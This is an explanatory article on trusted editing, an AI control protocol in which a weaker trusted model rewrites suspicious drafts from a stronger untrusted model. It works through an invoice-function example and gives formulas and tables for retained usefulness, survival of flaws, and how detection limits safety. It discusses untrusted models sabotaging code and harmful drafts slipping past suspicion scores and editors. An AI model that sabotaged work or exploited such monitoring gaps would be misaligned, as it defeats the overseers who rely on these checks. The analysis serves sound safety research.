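# Trusted editing: a weaker, trusted AI model rewrites a stronger model's output

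## What trusted editing is, and how it differs from flagging, blocking and replacing

Trusted editing is a safety arrangement in which a weaker AI model that the developer trusts rewrites suspicious output from a stronger model that may not be trustworthy. The stronger model first drafts some code, a report or an answer to a question. If the draft looks suspicious, the trusted model rewrites it before anyone uses it. The hope is to use most of the stronger model's skill while a safer model writes the final version of anything suspicious. *AI Control* (Greenblatt et al., 2024), a paper on safeguards against models that try to defeat them, proposed the arrangement and tested it on coding tasks, where it improved safety but somewhat reduced usefulness. Redwood Research first released the paper in December 2023.

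### Why use a model that nobody fully trusts

The stronger model is called the *untrusted model* and the weaker one the *trusted model*. "Untrusted" means that the developer has not been able to rule out that the model might work against its users, though it may well be harmless.

The simplest precaution would be to leave such a model switched off, but the strength that makes it worrying also makes it useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks which, in limited use inside the company, failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, shows what the company would have lost by retiring the model. Its mathematical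 work had, by OpenAI's account, led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The persistence that kept the model working for so long also gave it more chances to do things its users did not want. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring, but editing is meant for the same situation, where a model is too useful to retire but not safe enough to run without supervision.

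A weaker model deserves more trust mostly because it can do less. To get a harmful flaw past a reviewer, a model has to plan the flaw, hide it and keep the rest of the work convincing. Developers can test whether a model is able to do this, and one that can't do it in tests is unlikely to manage it in real use. An older model also has a longer record of use. Neither reason is proof, and whether a particular editor deserves trust is a separate question.

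*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, July 2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers scalable oversight, meaning techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones. It lists as an open problem how to monitor smarter, untrusted systems with a combination of people and "relatively trusted weaker systems". A core gap it identifies is that the overseeing AIs' own alignment, meaning whether they follow the goals their developers intended, is unverified. It also warns that some of the usual techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. Its examples are mostly monitoring and debate between models. In trusted editing, the weaker system also changes the work, so its own mistakes end up in the product.

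### From task to release

Suppose a shop asks the untrusted model to write a function that totals an invoice. The model's output before any edit is called the *draft*. The draft correctly multiplies each price by its quantity, applies the volume discounts, calculates the tax line by line and rounds to the cent. Its only flaw is that it doesn't check that quantities are positive. If a customer enters −3 for an item priced at 20, the total before tax is −60, which means the shop owes the customer money.

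This is an ordinary programming mistake. The leading example in MITRE's *CWE-1284*, an entry in a public catalogue of common software weaknesses, is almost the same, down to the price of 20. MITRE's *CVE-2020-11007* records a real case, in which Shopizer, a program for running online shops, allowed a negative cart total until version 2.11.0. A sabotaged function could look exactly the same. Editing is appealing partly because the editor can repair the function without deciding whether its author meant harm.

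The next step is a *suspicion score*, an estimate of how likely the draft is to contain something harmful. The trusted model can supply it, and the developer sets a threshold above which a draft goes to the editor. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2024) uses a simple version. A customer-service bot holds a passcode that it must not reveal, and several language models independently check its reply. If *k* or more of them disapprove, the bot writes a new reply and they vote again. The number of disapprovals is the score, and *k* is the threshold. A lower *k* catches more bad replies but also rejects more harmless ones.

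It is unclear how high the invoice function should score, because public records disagree about the severity of the Shopizer flaw. OSV's *GHSA-w8rc-pgxq-x2cj* rates it "critical", while MITRE's record gives it 6.5, or "medium". If databases disagree this much about a flaw whose workings are fully known, a model's score for an undiscovered flaw will be rough at best. Some bad drafts will score below any practical threshold and never reach the editor.

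Above the threshold, the trusted model edits the draft. It can *patch* the draft, keeping everything except what it judges wrong. In this example, it would add a line that refuses quantities below one. Or it can *rebuild* the function, writing it again and keeping only what it understands. MITRE addresses a similar choice in checking input, advising programmers to accept what they know to be good and not to rely only on searching for bad input, because the search is likely to miss something. A rebuild is closer to that advice than a patch is, but it loses features, such as a discount rule that the editor could not understand.

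The system then either releases the edited draft or sends it through another round of editing. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for answers that infer private facts about people, damage reputations or confirm dangerous falsehoods. An evaluator model reads the question and the draft and writes a critique, then an editor model uses the critique to revise the draft. This repeats until the evaluator finds no more problems or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. If it reaches the limit, the user gets the latest version, even if it still has problems. A developer who wants to release only approved drafts has to add a rule for those that run out of rounds.

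Two quantities describe how well this arrangement works. The *retained share* is the fraction of the stronger model's advantage over the editor that remains after editing. If the stronger model solves 90 of 100 tasks, the editor alone solves 60, and edited drafts solve 80, then 20 of the 30 points of advantage remain and the retained share is two thirds. It falls below zero if the edited drafts are worse than what the editor would have written alone. The *survival rate* is the share of harmful flaws in edited drafts that remain after the edit. It does not count flaws in drafts that scored too low to be edited, so a lot of harm can get through even when the survival rate is low.

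### Six ways to treat a suspicious draft

Editing is one of six things a developer can do with the invoice function once its score has crossed the threshold. The easiest is to pass it on anyway. The shop gets its discounts and tax rules immediately, and the outcome depends on whether a customer ever types a minus sign. This may be reasonable for a script that one person will run once on known figures, but for a public checkout it amounts to ignoring the score.

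Flagging sends the draft to a person. A programmer who reads the invoice function with a warning attached will probably spot the missing check. The programmer can also ask the shop whether it records returns as negative quantities, which no model in the arrangement can answer reliably. If it does, a blanket ban on negative quantities would break refunds. Reviewing flags takes human time, so flagging only works if flags are rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI used a monitor for five months to check tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity and went to staff for review, and many of those came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. That is fewer than one in ten thousand, if a conversation counts as one run. The monitor checked runs after the agents had acted, and OpenAI hopes that a faster monitor will allow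 checks beforehand.

When flags are more frequent, the reviewer becomes the weak point. The companion report on AI agents to Casper and Mindermann's text cites Anthropic and Perplexity on approval fatigue, which is when people who see confirmation requests all day start to approve them without looking. According to the same report, Microsoft would send only the higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. That sounds right, but whether a person reviews an action then depends on the score again.

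Blocking withholds the draft and gives the user a refusal or nothing at all. If the shop never receives the invoice function, the function can't do any harm, but the shop doesn't get its invoices either. Every false alarm therefore discards a whole piece of good work. Blocking also works only on the drafts it detects. Suleymanov and colleagues tried two existing safety classifiers, models that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, on the sensitive answers in their tests. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.01 and 0.17. A filter that weak would have let nearly all of the leaks through. Editing and replacement would fail in the same way if they relied on a classifier's signal.

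*Replacement*, or fallback, discards the draft and has the trusted model do the task alone, as some commercial products already do. The shop gets a working function, but the retained share is zero by definition. The function might lack the volume discounts, or calculate tax a cent off on long invoices. Replacement protects against bad intent in the draft's author but does little about ordinary error. The new function may accept negative quantities too, because the trusted model, though unlikely to sabotage the shop, is the weaker programmer and weaker programmers tend to forget such checks.

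The trusted model can also send comments back to the untrusted model, which then revises its own work. For example, the trusted model writes "negative quantities give negative totals", and the untrusted model corrects its invoice function. This option may produce the best quality of all, because the model that understood the discount rules also makes the repair. Such loops are common where trust is not at issue. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes several in which one model drafts, scores its own draft and revises. In one method, called RAIN, a model whose draft scores too low goes back to an earlier point in the text and continues differently from there. The study counts it as a benefit that such methods only refine what the model was already disposed to produce, and so preserve its performance. With an untrusted model this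 is also a problem, because a bad disposition can affect the revision just as it affected the draft. The comments also show the model what the checker noticed. *Resampling*, which means asking the untrusted model for one or more further drafts of the same task, reveals less to the model, but the new drafts still come from it. A second invoice function might include a check for negative quantities simply by luck.

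That leaves editing. It takes a second model's time on every suspicious draft and can lower the draft's quality. It also depends on the editor detecting the flaw and choosing the right repair, which isn't always obvious. According to OSV, the Shopizer fix changes any negative quantity to 1. This removes the negative total, but a customer who enters −3 now has one item in the cart that they may never have wanted. The fix could instead have refused the order or treated the line as a return. All three repairs remove the flaw, but they leave the shop with different rules about money. An editor that picks one silently has made a business decision, which is a reason to have it report what it changed.

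Suleymanov and colleagues give early figures on how much usefulness editing loses compared with refusal, though they studied self-correction, which doesn't involve trust between models. Across 13 models, their method cut the share of answers with a sensitive leak from 78% to 51%, while usefulness, as rated by another model from 0 to 10, fell from 6.04 to 5.45. A refusal would have scored far lower on usefulness. Most of the reduction in leaks came from a safety instruction in the prompt, which brought leaks down to 55% and usefulness to 5.55 without any editing. The editing loop lowered leaks by another four percentage points and usefulness by another 0.1 points. The loop helped GPT-5 more, cutting leaks from 37% with the instruction alone to 28%. Leaks stayed at 38% for GPT-OSS-20B and rose from 23% to 27% for Llama-3.3-8B.

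The models also edited in different ways. GPT-5's answers grew by 110 characters on average, because it rewrote the sensitive passages and added context. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that smaller models in the same experiments mostly deleted, removing 50–73% of the text. This result is awkward for trusted editing, since the editor is by design the weaker model. An editor that cuts whatever it finds doubtful from the invoice function comes close to blocking it.

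A developer can combine these treatments. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) write in *Second Key Update*, an update to the International AI Safety Report, that all current techniques for managing AI risk are flawed but that layering them gives much stronger protection. The shop could have most suspicious drafts edited, send those that touch payments to a person, and replace a draft when the editor reports that it cannot follow the code.

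## Patching a draft, rebuilding it, or writing from the stronger model's instructions

An editor that cannot follow part of a draft can patch the draft and leave that part in, or rebuild the draft without it. A developer can also have the stronger model write only instructions, which the weaker model then uses to write the product.

The choice matters a lot for long drafts but hardly at all for short ones like the invoice function, where the editor understands every line. Suppose the shop asks for a complete billing program and the untrusted model writes 600 correct lines, of which the trusted model can follow 500. The other 100 divide an order's discount among its items, so that a customer who returns one gets the right refund. A 10.00 discount on three equally priced items comes to 3.33 each, with a cent left over, and the code has a rule for which item gets the cent. The trusted model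 can see that these lines sort and adjust amounts, but it can't work out why.

### Keeping whatever looks right

If the trusted model patches this program, the 100 lines reach the shop unchanged unless the editor flags them. Here that is the best possible result, because the draft is correct. But patching relies on the editor catching anything harmful. If those lines had moved the spare cents into somebody's private account and the editor had missed it, they would have reached the shop exactly as the untrusted model wrote them.

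A suspicious editor can also do damage. If it's told to remove anything odd, it might replace the 100 lines with a simple division, which would make some invoices wrong by a cent. So the result depends heavily on what the developer tells the editor to do with code it can't explain. A developer who tells it to rewrite all such code is in effect asking it to rebuild those parts.

Patches are at least easy to review. A programmer can read five changed lines in a minute, and any tests the draft passed are still some evidence about the other 595. After a rebuild, all 600 lines are new, and the shop has to test everything again.

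### How security software rebuilds files

Computer security has long faced a similar choice with documents from strangers, which can carry hidden code that attacks the computer opening them. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, describes two treatments. Sanitisation, which resembles patching, removes or alters the active parts of a file and leaves the rest as intact as possible, for example by deleting the JavaScript from a PDF. Conversion, which resembles rebuilding, turns the file into another format, such as a PDF into plain text or a spreadsheet into a bare table of values. GCSB considers sanitisation less secure and recommends it only where conversion is not appropriate.

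A filter can remove only the bad parts it detects. *Safe Documents*, a page from the US military research agency DARPA, explains that attackers get past such filters by exploiting gaps in how the filters interpret the file format. Rebuilding avoids some of this problem because it follows MITRE's advice to accept what is known to be good.

Security engineers call the rebuilding of files *content disarm and reconstruction*, or CDR. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) gives a small example involving polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once, such as a picture that is also a program. The paper's tool, ImSan, loads the picture into an ordinary imaging library and writes a new image file. The new file has no data before or after the picture or in the comment fields, which are the places where the second file would have been. ImSan therefore works without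 finding the hidden file or determining whether it is dangerous. The paper leaves testing commercial CDR tools to later work.

Dangerzone, a tool from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, treats whole documents this way. According to Starlog, it opens the document in a sealed-off environment without network access and turns each page into a grid of coloured pixels. A separate program outside that environment then builds a new PDF from the pixels. A picture of a page can't run code, so this removes any macro (a small program inside an Office document). It also removes working links, form fields and spreadsheet formulas, though most of them were harmless.

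The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turned the idea into a general design, its pattern for safely importing data. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, a page by a seller of such software, summarizes the pattern as "transform and verify". Software first converts a complicated file into a much simpler format, and a separate component then verifies the result. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), from another vendor, lists the requirements in more detail: a hardware device must check that the simple data has a valid structure, hardware or software must check that it is valid for the application that will receive it, and files inside other files must go through the same process. Separating the two steps is useful because the converter has to open the dangerous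 file and might be compromised by it, while the verifier handles only the simple version.

The NCSC is now retiring this pattern and will replace it with new ones over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new guidance treats moving data between systems as a pipeline of functions that gradually builds confidence in the data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) likewise warns against seeing the task as a single appliance between two networks.

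Trusted editing normally has no such separation, because the trusted model reads the whole draft, including any text that might influence how it edits. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes Prism, a safer reader for Office documents that works out what a person would see on the page. Its main component is a conventional program that never treats a document's content as instructions, which can't be guaranteed when the editor is a language model.

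### What a rebuild loses

CDR depends on the rules of file formats. *The Metadata Anonymization Toolkit* (2012) describes a tool that strips identifying details from files by deleting every field it doesn't recognise. The tool can do this without breaking the file because the format's structure is documented. Even so, a file made with Adobe's products can lose information that Adobe stored in its own extensions to the format. The tool could not process old Microsoft Word files at all, because nobody outside Microsoft had fully worked out how they were built. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus goes further and asks engineers to model a data format completely, down to how the data is encoded for transmission, and to generate the checking software from that model.

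The billing program is closer to the old Word file. The editor has no specification showing which of the 600 lines it can safely leave out. If it drops the 100 lines about discounts, the rest may call functions that no longer exist, and the program won't run. More probably, the editor replaces them with simpler code that divides the discount equally and loses the cent. The shop then gets a slightly wrong program, although the draft was right. The more the draft exceeds the editor's ability, the more a rebuild loses, which is a serious drawback in a method meant to make use of a stronger model.

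The comparison with files also fails because different things count as harmful. CDR removes active or hidden content but preserves the meaning of the page, so if a PDF shows a fraudster's bank account number, Dangerzone's clean copy shows it too. In a sabotaged program, the harm comes from what the code does, often in lines that the editor can easily read. A rebuild removes the harm only if the editor understands what those lines do. If the draft computes "price times quantity" without checking for negative quantities, an editor that rewrites it in its own style can easily leave out the check too.

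Even an honest reading may be wrong. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* notes that different programs can display the same Office file differently, so a copy made with one program preserves only that program's interpretation. Prism therefore calculates as much as it can from the format's specification and displays the document only to determine what the specification doesn't, such as the order in which text is read. A rebuilt billing program is also one model's interpretation of the draft. The only thing to check it against is the shop's original request, which probably didn't mention spare cents.

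### The "Chinese Wall" study

Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, tested having the stronger model write only instructions, in order to avoid copyright trouble. Strong coding models may have learned from code whose licence restricts its use, and they sometimes reproduce such code. The study borrows a method that companies have used to copy each other's products. One team takes the product apart and writes a detailed specification, and a second team that has never seen the product builds a new one from the specification. Phoenix Technologies claimed on these grounds that its copy of the IBM PC's start-up software was legally distinct.

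Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that led two coding leaderboards at the time, served as the first team. Three weaker models each served as the second. Comma has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on openly licensed text. Starcoder2 Instruct has 16 billion parameters and was trained on code that its owners could ask to have removed. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was trained on undisclosed data, and the study included it as the best open model whose makers had taken at least some care over licences. The weaker models were "trusted" only in the sense that their training data raised fewer legal worries. Nobody suspected Gemini of sabotage, and the study measured only usefulness.

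The benchmark, CanItEdit, consists of 105 hand-written problems in editing Python code. Each problem has starting code, tests, and a request in a detailed and a short version. Gemini read the request and the code, then added comments at the places that needed changing. The weaker model then wrote the edit from the commented code and the original request. Each model made 20 attempts at every problem. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests.

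| Weaker model | Detailed request, alone | Detailed request, with instructions | Short request, alone | Short request, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9.14 | 21.24 | 7.67 | 17.14 |
| Starcoder2 Instruct | 35.10 | 42.05 | 26.00 | 34.67 |
| Phi-4 | 54.71 | 68.67 | 49.62 | 55.33 |

Gemini alone passed 57.66% of the time on detailed requests and 53.60% on short ones. Comma more than doubled its score with Gemini's help, but its retained share on detailed requests was only about a quarter, and Starcoder2's was just under a third. With Gemini's help, Phi-4 did better than Gemini alone, so its retained share was above one. But Gemini had led Phi-4 by only three points before that help, and the ratio means little when the gap is that small.

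The instructions also made the edits tidier. The study counted changed lines that no test covered, as a sign of unnecessary changes. On detailed requests, this count fell for all three models, including a drop from 0.47 to 0.14 for Phi-4. Fewer unrequested lines would help in trusted editing, because the shop has to check each one without a test.

The instructions compared less well when Phi-4 had 20 attempts at each problem. On detailed requests, Phi-4 solved 73% of the problems at least once on its own and 72% with instructions. On short requests, its score fell from 67% to 60% with instructions. This is probably because Gemini wrote only one set of instructions per problem and every attempt used it, so poor instructions could make all 20 attempts fail in the same way. Gemini working alone solved 94% of the problems with detailed requests at least once, so a second set of instructions might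 have fixed many of the failures.

### Aider's architect and editor

The coding tool Aider divides the work in a similar way for a different reason. Aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024) explains that OpenAI's o1 models reasoned well but often failed to put their changes into the format the tool needed. Aider therefore introduced a mode in which one model, the architect, describes a solution in any format, and another, the editor, turns that description into file edits. Aider's *Chat modes* warns that the two requests can take longer and cost more than one.

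The editor can be clearly weaker than the architect without making the result worse. On Aider's own benchmark in 2024, o1-preview scored 79.7% alone, GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and the pair scored 80.5% with o1-preview as architect and GPT-4o as editor. Aider (2025) later paired DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a newer benchmark. R1 scored 56.9% alone, Sonnet 51.6%, and the pair 64.0% with Sonnet as editor. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes this benchmark as 225 difficult programming problems, where a model that fails a problem sees the test results and gets a second attempt. The pair solved about 16 more problems than R1 did alone. R1 had used the wrong format in 3.1% of cases, or about seven problems, so better formatting explains less than half of the gain.

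Some of the rest probably comes from doing the job in two steps. In Aider's 2024 results, GPT-4o rose from 71.4% to 75.2% when it did both steps itself, and Sonnet rose from 77.4% to 80.5%. The same effect may have helped Phi-4 overtake Gemini in the Chinese Wall study. But the effect isn't dependable, as OpenAI's full o1 gained nothing from having Sonnet as its editor. An experiment that gave Sonnet R1's private reasoning as well as its answer appeared to score lower than one that gave it only the answer.

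Single models soon caught up with the pair. Willison, in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, records 64.9% for that model alone about a month later, and CodeSOTA's *GPT-5 Leads Aider Polyglot at 88%* reports a still higher score for a single model. Once one model can do both jobs, programmers have little reason to use two unless they don't trust the stronger one.

For that developer, Aider's scores are less encouraging than they look. Hanmongkolchai points out that Aider's architect may write actual code. The editor can then copy that code into the files. Aider presents it as an advantage that the editor doesn't need to reason much about the solution, but trusted editing relies on that reasoning as a check. Without it, a sabotaged function could pass from the architect's answer into the shop's program without the editor considering what it does.

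### When the instructions are wrong

Plain instructions might work fairly well for the billing program. The untrusted model could write: "Round each item's share of the discount down, then give the spare cents to the items that lost the most to rounding." A trusted model that couldn't tell what the 100 lines were for can probably follow that sentence and write its own version. None of the untrusted model's code would reach the shop, but the shop would lose anything the untrusted model left out of its instructions, perhaps that a refund has to include the same spare cent.

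How much that matters depends on what the weaker model learned in training. In an early trial, Hanmongkolchai had GPT-4o mini write instructions for a famous shortcut from the video game Quake III Arena, which quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number. The shortcut needs a particular constant, which the instructions called "a magic number" without giving its value. Starcoder2 filled in the constant from its training and wrote working code, while Comma, which apparently hadn't learned the shortcut, produced an invalid method.

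Instructions can also make a capable editor worse. One CanItEdit problem requires checking that a password contains a special character. Gemini's instructions gave a list of 14 as an example, and in the study's sample outputs all three weaker models copied it. Phi-4 on its own had used Python's built-in list of 32 punctuation marks, and Gemini's own solution had 20. The copied list lacks a question mark, so a password like "sunflower?" fails the check, though it would pass with either of the other lists. The weaker models also made mistakes of their own. Starcoder2 returned only the new function, without the existing code, and Comma deleted the function that checks the password's length, which broke its program.

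This was an innocent error, but a harmful choice could spread the same way. An editor that reads "treat every order above 500 as already paid" has a fair chance of noticing the problem, because the instruction states it plainly. An example value or a missing step is much harder to notice. Instructions that never mention negative quantities look complete, so the editor has to think of the check itself. More detailed instructions make this worse in one respect, because they leave the weaker model less to decide. Gemini's comments on the password problem, for example, named the variable, supplied the characters and spelled out the loop.

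A developer could limit what the instructions can express. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, a commentary on rules for industrial control systems, describes a hypothetical AI that sends settings to a factory. The AI would choose "low" or "high" instead of turning a drum to 23.2 degrees, and would request a point 73% of the way through the factory's established safe range instead of 352 °C. A simple program can then check every message against a list of permitted forms. The commentary concedes that this is hard to do in practice, since most factories have to use the protocols their suppliers provide. The approach suits settings that the factory can list in advance, but a billing program involves far too many decisions to list.

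## The arithmetic of safety and usefulness

A patch keeps most of a draft and a rebuild keeps less of it, but the same formula describes both. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained small models to correct the output of other models, and wrote the process as two steps:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) × pθ(y | y₀, x), where the sum runs over every possible draft y₀.

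Here x is the task and y is the final output. The first factor, p₀(y₀ | x), is the chance that the first model writes the draft y₀ given the task. The second factor, pθ(y | y₀, x), is the chance that the editor turns that draft into y given both the task and the draft. Training adjusts the editor's parameters, θ, and leaves the first model unchanged. Multiplying the two factors gives the chance of reaching y through one particular draft, and the sum adds these chances over all possible drafts.

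Suppose the untrusted model includes the check for negative quantities in 80% of its drafts of the invoice function. The editor keeps the check 95% of the time when it's there and adds it half the time when it's missing. The function the shop gets then has the check in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of cases.

At one extreme, the editor copies every draft, so pθ is 1 when y equals y₀ and 0 otherwise. The output is then exactly as good and as dangerous as the draft. At the other extreme, the editor ignores the draft, so pθ is the same whatever y₀ is. The probabilities of the drafts add up to 1 and drop out of the formula, which leaves only what the editor would have written alone, so this case is equivalent to replacement.

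*Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) uses the same formula for a small model that corrects the answers of larger ones. The small model first learns to copy answers unchanged, then learns from corrected ones. Starting with copying improved its results on both datasets where this was tested. In trusted editing, a habit of copying would carry the same risk as patching.

If the editor also receives a critique of the draft, as in *FactCorrector* (2026), the critique becomes one more input to pθ. A trusted model that gives a draft a high suspicion score could likewise pass its reasons to the editor.

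### The retained share

Let S be the average quality of unedited drafts, W the quality of what the editor writes alone, and E the quality of edited drafts, all measured on the same tasks. The retained share is

R = (E − W) / (S − W).

R is 1 for an editor that copies the draft and 0 for one that ignores it. With S = 80, W = 50 and R = 0.7, edited drafts score E = 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71. These numbers are illustrative, as measured values vary widely between tasks.

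R becomes unreliable when S and W are close. If S is 52 and W is 50, a one-point error in measuring E changes R by 0.5, while with a gap of 30 points it changes R by only 0.03. In the Chinese Wall study, for example, Phi-4's R on detailed requests comes to a meaningless 4.7.

R is misleading when S is below W. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the other's worked solution in view. Alone, Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right and Mistral got 34.6%. With Llama's solutions in view, Mistral reached 85.2%, so R was 1.03. With Mistral's solutions in view, Llama fell to 67.4%. The numerator and denominator are then both negative, −16.4 and −49.2, so R is 0.33. That looks like a modest success, but the editor would have scored 16 points higher without the draft. A developer should therefore report S, W and E next to R, and omit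 R unless S is clearly higher than W.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used the same fraction earlier, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and called it "performance gap recovered". They trained a strong model on labels from a weak one, some of them wrong, and compared it with the same strong model trained on correct labels. The fraction is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as the model trained on correct labels. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but only about 10% on predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

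These figures don't transfer to trusted editing, because in Burns and colleagues' experiments the strong model gives the final answer and can disregard its teacher's errors, whereas in trusted editing the weaker model writes the final version. But their work does suggest that an R measured on one pair of models may not hold for another, such as when next year's untrusted model replaces this year's. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the strong model grew, while on language tasks it rose. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that in image recognition the share fell steadily as the gap between the models widened.

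### What an edit repairs and what it ruins

In the illustration, editing costs nine points, but an average like this can hide a lot of movement in both directions. Reitich separates the *correction rate* c, which is the share of bad drafts that the edit makes good, from the *corruption rate* γ, the share of good drafts that it spoils. With quality written as a fraction of tasks solved, the two rates determine E exactly:

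E = S − Sγ + (1 − S)c.

Suppose the editor spoils 15% of the good drafts (γ) and repairs 15% of the bad ones (c). Out of 100 drafts, 80 are good and 20 are bad, so it spoils 12 and repairs 3, which leaves 71 good drafts. The editor loses nine points even though the two rates are equal, because there are four times as many good drafts to spoil as bad ones to repair. To break even, c would have to be four times γ. If the untrusted model solved 95% of the tasks, c would have to be 19 times γ. An unchanged editor therefore loses more points as the untrusted model improves.

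*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found the same effect when 29 open models revised their own answers. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. Its overall score fell by about one percentage point, even though it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones.

The rates also depend on the editor's input. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When Reitich also gave it material from Mistral, it broke 100.

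### Editing only the suspicious drafts

If most drafts are good, the obvious remedy is to leave most of them alone. Let q be the share of drafts that the system edits, d the chance that a harmful draft is among them, and s the survival rate. Usefulness is then

(1 − q)S + qE,

and the share of harmful drafts that still do harm is

(1 − d) + ds.

The first term, 1 − d, covers harmful drafts that never reach the editor, and ds covers those that reach it and keep their flaw. Suppose q = 0.1, d = 0.6 and s = 0.2, and 100 of 10,000 drafts are harmful. The system flags 1,000 drafts, of which 60 are harmful and 940 are false alarms. The editor removes the flaw from 48 of the 60 and misses it in 12. Those 12 and the 40 harmful drafts that the system didn't flag make 52 that still do harm.

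| Treatment | Usefulness | Share of harmful drafts that still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release every draft | 80 | 1.00 |
| Edit flagged drafts | 79.1 | 0.52 |
| Replace flagged drafts | 77 | 0.40 |
| Block flagged drafts | 72 | 0.40 |
| Edit every draft | 71 | 0.20 |
| Replace every draft | 50 | 0.00 |

Blocking is the only clearly bad choice here, because replacement prevents the same harm and keeps five more points of usefulness. The choice among the others depends on how bad the harm is. If usefulness is the percentage of tasks solved, editing the flagged drafts loses 90 solved tasks out of 10,000 and prevents 48 harmful outputs, or about two tasks lost per harmful output prevented. Replacing those drafts instead loses another 210 tasks and prevents 12 more harmful outputs, or 17.5 tasks per output. Moving from replacement to editing every draft loses 30 tasks for each further harmful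 output prevented. A developer willing to lose up to five tasks to prevent one harmful output should edit the flagged drafts, and one willing to lose up to 20 should replace them. If only one draft in 1,000 were harmful, all these ratios would be ten times as high.

Zhang proposes a similar calculation for deciding when a model should revise its answer, with one weight for the damage a revision does and another for the computation it uses. The experiments cover only the simplest case, where damaging an answer counts as much as fixing one and computation has no weight, and neither setting is sensible for sabotage.

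Editing also lets a developer act on more drafts for the same overall loss, an advantage the table doesn't show. Editing a draft loses nine points on average and replacing it loses 30, so a developer willing to lose three points overall can replace a tenth of the drafts or edit a third of them. Lowering the threshold to flag a third would also catch more of the harmful ones. Editing prevents more harm than replacement if d rises from 0.6 to more than 0.75, because removing 80% of the harm from 75% of the harmful drafts prevents as much as replacing 60% of them. Whether d rises that far depends on the suspicion score. If the harmful drafts missed at the higher threshold look completely ordinary, lowering it mostly adds false alarms.

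### What the figures assume

The table treats flagged drafts as being of average difficulty, but they might well be harder, since complicated code looks more suspicious. If the untrusted model scored 60 on them and the editor alone scored 20, the same R of 0.7 would give E = 48, and editing would lower usefulness to 78.8 instead of 79.1. That is a small change, but R may also be different on hard tasks. Reitich used rates from a mixture of arithmetic problems to predict results on new problems, and the average error rose from under one percentage point on the same mixture to about seven points when the new problems all had the same number of nested operations.

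Flagged drafts could also be worse than average, which would make editing them more likely to help. In one test by Welleck and colleagues, 73.5% of programs were correct after a corrector edited all of them. The share was 78.2% when it edited only the wrong ones, but that required knowing the right answers. Zhang trained a program to decide from the first answer alone whether a model should revise it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on the reading test with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them, and 86.0% when it revised only those the program picked. But on questions about cause and effect, the same method left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have given 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory. Also, a suspicion score is meant to detect sabotage, and the drafts it flags may not be the ones with ordinary mistakes.

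Another assumption is that harmful drafts are rare. S counts a sabotaged program as useful if it passes the tests. This hardly matters when one draft in 100 is harmful, but it would distort every row of the table if one in five were.

The rows for replacement also depend on the assumption that the trusted model's own version is not equally harmful, which may not be true of the invoice function. If a fifth of the replacements had an equally harmful flaw, replacing flagged drafts would leave 0.52 of the harm, the same as editing them, and would still be 2.1 points less useful than editing.

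The figure for editing everything is probably the most optimistic in the table. It applies the survival rate of 0.2 to all 100 harmful drafts, including the 40 that didn't look suspicious. If the same trusted model scores and edits the drafts, it may miss a flaw when editing that it already missed when scoring. With a survival rate of 0.6 for those 40, editing everything would leave 0.36 of the harm instead of 0.20, a small benefit for the eight points of usefulness lost.

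### Detection sets the limit

Selective editing leaves at least 1 − d of the harm, however good the editor is, because drafts that aren't selected never reach the editor. The next table gives the share of harmful drafts that still do harm for different values of d and s.

| Chance that a harmful draft is flagged (d) | Perfect editor (s = 0) | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
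| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

When d is 0.2, making the editor perfect reduces the remaining harm only from 0.84 to 0.80. Raising d to 0.6 with the original editor would reduce it to 0.52. The editor matters far more when detection is good. At d = 0.9, a perfect editor leaves 45 percentage points less harm than one that misses half the flaws.

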